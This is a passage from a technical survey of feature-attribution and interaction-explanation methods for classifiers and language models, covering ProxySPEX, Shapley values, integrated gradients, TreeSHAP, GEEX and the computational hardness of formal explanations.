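Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of queries by also assuming that the smaller interactions within a strong one tend to be strong. They listed the strongest interactions in each of 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They then dropped one component at a time from every interaction and found that, on average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller interactions were also on the list. This evidence comes from SPEX's approximations of the models, because computing the exact terms is infeasible for inputs this large.

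Boosted trees are good at learning functions with this structure. A decision tree splits the masks by one component and then splits each group by another. To find a pair, it normally has to split on one member first, and that split improves the fit only if the component has some effect by itself. Boosting adds many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

ProxySPEX queries the model with coin-toss masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs, and converts the trees into Fourier terms. The conversion is exact and works from the leaves upwards. For the double negative, a tree might split on *never* first and then on *fails*:

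1. If *never* is present, the scores are 3 with *fails* and −1 without it. Their average is 1 and half their difference is 2, so this branch is 1 + 2 s_fails.
2. If *never* is absent, the scores are −1 and 1, so the branch is 0 − 1 s_fails.
3. The average of the two branches is 0.5 + 0.5 s_fails. Half their difference is 0.5 + 1.5 s_fails, which the conversion multiplies by s_never.

Adding the two results gives the same four terms as before. ProxySPEX then keeps the largest terms. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set on reviews and captioned images.

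Butler and colleagues gave each method between 2 and 8 times *d* log₂ *d* queries, which is about 7,000 to 28,000 for a review of 400 words. On average, ProxySPEX's R² was 15% to 25% higher than that of the Lasso without interactions. SPEX was competitive with the Lasso only at the larger budgets, so with few queries, ignoring interactions is better than searching for them with SPEX.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the queries on reviews of 256 to 512 words and on captioned images with 60 to 85 components. It ran only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the images, because fitting the trees takes time. The tenfold reduction in queries may not hold for longer texts. With 1,000 components, even the smallest budget in that experiment would be about 20,000 queries, roughly half as many as SPEX makes.

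### When many terms matter

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the function isn't sparse. Even very simple rules can produce functions that aren't sparse. A classifier that outputs 1 only if 20 particular components are all present is the product of 20 factors (1 + s_i)/2, which expands into about a million terms of equal size. The same happens if any one of the 20 components is enough, as when a contract repeats a fact in 20 places.

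SPEX also works poorly on a weighted sum of 1,000 equally important words. Each of the 256 sums contains about four of these terms, so decoding fails. An ordinary regression would easily fit such a function.

ProxySPEX has a different weakness, which is that its boosted trees can struggle to learn large interactions with no smaller ones inside them. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten such interactions of five components each. The trees learned it poorly, even though it has only ten terms, because no single component gives a useful first split.

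A low R² on fresh masks reveals many of these failures. Butler and colleagues used 1,000 such masks per text. The test is less useful when a fact appears in 20 places, because the output then hardly varies from mask to mask.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the fitted trees instead of the model's own. Their method, ProxySHAP, can correct for the difference as Regression MSR does for Shapley values. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. However, the noise in the correction grows with the number of components, *d*. For interactions of up to *k* components, the number of queries must be much larger than *d*^(*k*−1), which is a million for triples among 1,000 components. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30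 components, so an explanation of a long text will usually still describe the trees rather than the model.

### Paragraphs before sentences

Most of a long document has nothing to do with a particular answer, so an explanation method can score whole paragraphs first and then examine sentences only within the important ones. Some image methods similarly subdivide only the important regions.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA. They removed one passage at a time and measured how much the log-probability of the original answer fell. A paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. The sum would be too low if two sentences in a paragraph stated the same fact. The high correlation suggests that this is rare in HotpotQA, but contracts and legal files may contain more repetition.

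The method also deletes the unimportant paragraphs before scoring sentences, which shortens the remaining queries. The sentence scores then measure how the model uses the shortened document.

### Explaining a large model with a smaller one

A smaller model can do some or all of the scoring with much less computation. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used smaller Llama models to score answers generated by the large one. The sentence scores from the 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's scores, and those from the 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88.

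They also used the smaller model only to choose which sentences the large model would score again. The ten sentences that the 8-billion model ranked highest included 85% of those with exceptionally high scores in the large model, so this step missed the other 15%. Combining all their shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times faster, with some loss of accuracy.

Those models belong to one family and have similar training. Liu, Yu and colleagues also use small models from other families to explain models such as GPT-4o. They first test, on up to 50 inputs, whether explanations from the small model predict the large model's outputs at least 90% as well as explanations made by querying the large model. For each new input, they check whether both models give the same answer. If the answers differ, they build the explanation from queries to the large model instead.

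The explanations achieved over 90% of the fidelity of direct ones at 11% of the cost. With LIME and GPT-4o, the cost averaged about 11% on short film reviews but 29% on multiple-choice questions, including the cases where the method falls back on the large model.

The small model's explanations look less impressive in a practical test, where the goal was to remove as many worked examples as possible from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight sets of questions, random deletion removed 46% of the examples, the small model's explanations removed 55%, and GPT-4o's own explanations removed 60%. Liu, Yu and colleagues describe the small model's result as 91.7% of GPT-4o's, but random deletion alone achieves most of that. The small model's explanations provided only about two thirds of the improvement that GPT-4o's own made over random deletion.

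#### Choosing where to look

In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the small model only to narrow a long document down to a few sentences. The large model then scores the words in those sentences while the rest of the document stays fixed. They tested this method on yes/no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, measuring the effect of deleting the highest-scoring words (higher is better).

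| Method (questions about contracts) | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME on the whole document, large model | 0 | 0 |
| LIME on the whole document, small model | 0 | 0 |
| Small model chooses sentences, large model scores words | 0.481 | 0.524 |
| Large model does both | 0.489 | 0.535 |

LIME scores zero when it queries the small model, but it also scores zero when it queries the large model itself, presumably because 1,000 masks are far too few for thousands of words. The small model's zero is therefore not evidence that its reasons differ from the large model's. The last two rows are more informative. The small model chose sentences about as well as the large one did, so it seems able to find the sentences that matter to the large model. The experiment doesn't have the small model score words within those sentences, so it doesn't show whether the small model can also find the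 words that matter.

A true-or-false question in *SPEX* changes the trolley problem so that the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people, and adds that pulling the lever may strain you because you haven't stretched. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX traced the error to an interaction among both occurrences of *trolley* and the words *pulling* and *lever*, which suggests that the model was answering the original problem.

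Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, did about as badly, answering 11.8% correctly, but Kang and colleagues found that different parts of the text misled it. Many words in the sentence about stretching counted against the correct answer, and deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy to 20.8%. The two models would usually have passed a check that they give the same answer.

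## What access to the model's internals saves

A neural network's gradient gives, for each input value, the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly. Computing it takes a forward pass, which is an ordinary query, and then a backward pass from the score to the input. At each layer, the backward pass uses the chain rule to convert the score's sensitivity to the layer's outputs into its sensitivity to the layer's inputs. Every input value affects the score through the same later layers, so one backward pass is enough for all of them. Networks learn by the same procedure, but *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) points out that during training the backward pass stops before it reaches the input, because training doesn't change the input.

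With access to the model's internals, a forward pass and a backward pass give the gradient of the score with respect to every input value, and the two together typically take about as long as three queries. Someone without access can estimate the gradient by finite differences, which means changing each input value slightly in turn, querying the classifier, and dividing the change in score by the change in that value. This takes one query for the original image and one more for each input value.

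| 224 by 224 image | Input values | Finite differences | Forward and backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 50,176 | 50,177 queries | about 3 queries' worth |
| Colour | 150,528 | 150,529 queries | about 3 queries' worth |

At 1,000 queries a second, computing the gradient for a greyscale image takes 50 seconds by finite differences and about 3 milliseconds with access to the model's internals. Finite differences also need a precise score. If changing one pixel moves the score only in the sixth decimal place, an interface that rounds to four decimals will show no change, and one that returns only labels will almost never show any.

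### When the output has levelled off

A gradient describes small changes to the input, but removing a component is usually a large change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the difference with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, removing the input by replacing it with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, because a small change there has no effect on the output.

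Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input *b*, such as a black image, to the instance x. The value of input *i* is

(x_i − b_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line).

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct value of 1. The exact values of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(*b*), so a user can check whether the line has enough sample points by comparing the sum of the computed values with that difference.

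Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradients per explanation, which take roughly as much computing as 60 to 900 queries. Permutation sampling would need 50,177 queries to add the pixels of the greyscale image in one order. The choice of baseline still matters, because a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the classifier depends on that pixel being black.

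#### The same filter, three gradients

We can also evaluate the spam filter's formula, *lottery* + *free* × *prize* − *free* × *prize* × *lottery*, when each digit takes any value between 0 and 1. Its gradient then reproduces three of the explanations from earlier sections, depending on the point at which we compute it.

| Where we take the gradient | *lottery* | *free* and *prize*, each | Same result as |
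|---|---|---|---|
| At the full message | 0 | 0 | removing one word at a time |
| With every digit at ½ | 3/4 | 1/4 | Banzhaf values |
| Averaged from the empty to the full message | 2/3 | 1/6 | Shapley values |

Integrated gradients match the Shapley values for any formula that multiplies mask digits without raising them to a power. A real network may not behave like such a formula when the digits are between 0 and 1. For example, *free* × *prize*² has the same output as *free* × *prize* for every mask, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. Both words have a Shapley value of 1/2, but integrated gradients give *free* 1/3 and *prize* 2/3 because they also use fractional digits, which stand for partly present words that no real message contains.

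Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an instance of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, which is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the instance, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. They call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) proves that the methods agree if the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature.

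Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and proposes other sets of properties that only integrated gradients satisfies.

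### Exact Shapley values for decision trees

Gradients don't help explain a decision tree, because its output changes only when an input crosses a threshold. But the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the tree's structure to compute exact Shapley values without sampling.

The spam filter can be written as a tree that first checks for *lottery*, then for *free*, then for *prize*. Two of its leaves output 1:

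- Leaf A requires *lottery*.
- Leaf B requires *free* and *prize* but not *lottery*.

The tree's output is the sum of the leaves' contributions, so by additivity each word's Shapley value is the sum of its values for the two leaves. Adding *lottery* always activates leaf A, so its value for that leaf is 1. Leaf B is active only when *free* and *prize* are present and *lottery* is not. *Free* and *prize* each activate it in one of the six possible orders, when that word is added second and *lottery* last, so each has a value of 1/6. *Lottery* deactivates leaf B when it is added last, which happens in a third of the orders, so its value for that leaf is −1/3. The totals are 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for *lottery* and 1/6 for each of the others, as before.

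A short formula gives these fractions for any leaf from the number of its conditions that only the instance meets and the number that only the baseline meets. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each therefore take 3,200 small calculations, whether the data have 20 features or 20,000. This let Musco and Witter test their estimators against exact values for 101 components.

The exact answer still depends on how absent features are replaced. Using many real examples as baselines and averaging the results gives the values for independent sampling. Another version weights each branch by the share of training examples that went down it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists TreeSHAP, SHAP and KernelSHAP as methods whose results depend on what it means for a feature to be absent.

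*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms by how they remove features and how they make the calculation feasible. It also sets out the assumptions behind the shortcuts for linear, tree and deep models. In the linear case, which is the simplest, a feature's Shapley value with a fixed baseline is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the baseline's.

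### What stays hard with full access

Reading a decision tree also makes strict sufficiency easy to check. A set of features is sufficient if the path to every leaf with a different label includes a condition on one of those features that the instance fails. Checking this takes one pass through the leaves, whereas checking without access to the tree can take exponentially many queries.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder, because it requires choosing the fewest features that together rule out every opposing leaf. This problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it for all trees unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The table combines results from *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026). "Feasible" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "hard" means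 that none does under standard assumptions. An additive classifier computes a separate function of each feature, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The column for additive classifiers covers the case where each feature has a small, fixed set of possible values.

| Task, with full access | Decision tree | Additive classifier | Neural network or tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
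| Check that a set is strictly sufficient | feasible | feasible | hard |
| Find the smallest strictly sufficient set | hard | feasible | hard |
| Find the fewest features whose change alters the decision | feasible | feasible | hard |
| Compute the probability that the decision holds, with independent features | feasible | hard | hard |

Every column includes at least one task that is infeasible, even for the two kinds of model that people usually consider readable. The results in the additive column also depend on its condition. When features can take any numerical value, checking sufficiency stays feasible if the separate functions are splines but also becomes hard if they are neural networks.

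Requiring a set to be sufficient only with a stated probability can make the search harder. For a decision tree, finding even a minimal set, one from which no features can be dropped, is feasible under the strict definition but NP-hard under the probabilistic one. This is because fixing another feature can lower the probability that the label stays the same. In the "good, not bad" example, fixing *good* keeps the label positive with probability 0.75, but fixing both *good* and *not* lowers that to 0.5. A search that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop too early, when dropping two together would have worked.

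The February 2026 paper proves that this obstacle no longer applies if the probability is averaged over all instances instead of computed for one. Finding a minimal set is then feasible for any model that runs in polynomial time, provided that a fixed dataset represents the distribution of inputs. But such a set describes the classifier's general behaviour, so it doesn't explain why one applicant was refused. For a single instance, the problem stays NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with a fixed dataset. The paper also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest size.

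#### Shapley values of scores and labels

The October 2025 paper finds that exact Shapley values are much easier to compute for an additive model's total than for its label. If each feature has few possible values, the calculation is feasible for the total, because additivity lets one handle each feature separately. For the label, the calculation is #P-complete, which means as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. The threshold makes each feature's effect depend on all the others. Limiting the precision of the model's coefficients makes the label calculation feasible, because an algorithm can then count combinations by their total instead of listing them.

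The same paper lists Shapley values as #P-complete for tree ensembles even when the output is a number. TreeSHAP handles a sum of trees by adding up the values for each tree, so this result can only apply to ensembles that combine their trees in some other way, such as by majority vote. For boosted trees, exact Shapley values are easy to compute for the score before the threshold, but may not be for the final label.

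All these hardness results concern the worst case, and those for probabilities and Shapley values also concern exact answers. Sampling can still estimate an average such as a Banzhaf value to within 0.05 for any classifier, including a neural network. A particular network may also be much easier to analyse than the worst one of its size.

### Estimating gradients from queries

GEEX, a method that Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, introduced, approximates integrated gradients using only queries. For each query, it picks a random point on the line from the baseline to the instance and adds random noise ε to every pixel. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the estimated gradient is the average of

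f(noisy image) × ε / σ².

A pixel gets a positive gradient if the score tends to be higher when the noise makes that pixel brighter. As in integrated gradients, GEEX then multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference between the instance and the baseline.

In the tests, GEEX, RISE and LIME each made 5,000 queries per image. The score is the average proportional drop in the classifier's confidence as pixels are removed in order of importance, so higher is better. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains items of clothing, both at 28 by 28 pixels. The ImageNet photographs are 299 by 299 pixels.

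| Images (replacement) | Integrated gradients | GEEX | RISE | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (black) | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.309 |
| Fashion-MNIST (black) | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.357 |
| ImageNet (blurred) | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.400 |
| ImageNet (random values) | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.743 |

GEEX slightly beat integrated gradients on the small images, where 5,000 queries is a lot, since finite differences would need only 785 to estimate one full gradient of a 784-pixel image. Cai and Wunder attribute the advantage to GEEX sampling the line from the baseline to the image more densely, so integrated gradients with more steps might well match it.

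On ImageNet, GEEX did worse than integrated gradients but better than the other query methods. A colour photograph of that size has 268,203 input values, so 5,000 queries are less than 2% of what finite differences would need, and they reveal little about individual pixels. GEEX pairs each noise pattern with its negative. By a rough calculation for a linear classifier with *d* inputs, the squared error from *n* such pairs is about *d*/*n* times the squared length of the true gradient. With 2,500 pairs, the error vector is about half as long as the true gradient for a 784-pixel image, but ten times as long for the photograph. To reduce this error, Cai and Wunder blur the noise so that neighbouring pixels change together, but this also loses detail.

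By this formula, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to *d*. Cai and Wunder state in the first version of the paper that it grows exponentially with the size of the input, which seems too pessimistic for classifiers that are roughly linear near the instance.

The noise also means that GEEX's estimate generally converges to the gradient of a smoothed classifier, although Cai and Wunder say that it converges to the true gradient. In the levelled-off example, the true gradient at x = 2 is 0, but with σ = 1, which Cai and Wunder use for the small images, the estimate converges to about 0.16. In general, the smoothed and true gradients agree only as the noise becomes very small.

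Access to true gradients doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.378 on ImageNet when blurred values replaced the removed pixels, slightly worse than removing pixels in random order. When random values replaced them, it scored 0.856, well above random order.

### When to require access

Outsiders who have only a remote interface can still do nothing but query the system. Querying is also the only way to explain a system that mixes trees, networks and hand-written rules, because neither gradients nor TreeSHAP can handle the whole system. The auditing theorems place tighter limits on someone who can't query the system at all.

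Query-based explanations are also identical for two classifiers with identical outputs, apart from sampling error, if the masks and replacements are the same. Gradients have this property too, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that some methods that read a network's layers, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not. Rewriting the network can change these methods' results even if every output stays the same, so they are unsuitable for comparing models.

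Ayyar and colleagues argue for access by saying that a query method can show that a network relies on the wrong part of an image, but not which layers or filters are responsible. They conclude that such explanations can't be used to improve the network. They are right about the layers and filters, since no number of queries can distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways. But their conclusion goes too far, because the workers in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues improved a newsgroup classifier by deleting words that LIME had highlighted. An engineer needs access to repair a particular layer, but may not need it if the model can be retrained on better data.

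For most other tasks, access to the internals saves time but reveals nothing that a user couldn't in principle learn from queries. A developer who wants a pixel-level map of their own network should use gradients, which also saved time in the search of malware reports. A lender whose score is a sum of decision trees has no reason to estimate Shapley values by sampling, because they can be computed exactly from the trees.

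Models can still be compared when one of them is explained with a specialised algorithm. Shapley values have the same definition for every classifier, so a bank can compute them exactly for its boosted trees and estimate them by sampling for a neural network that might replace them. The two sets of values are comparable as long as they explain the same kind of score and use the same features and replacements. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies always report these choices.
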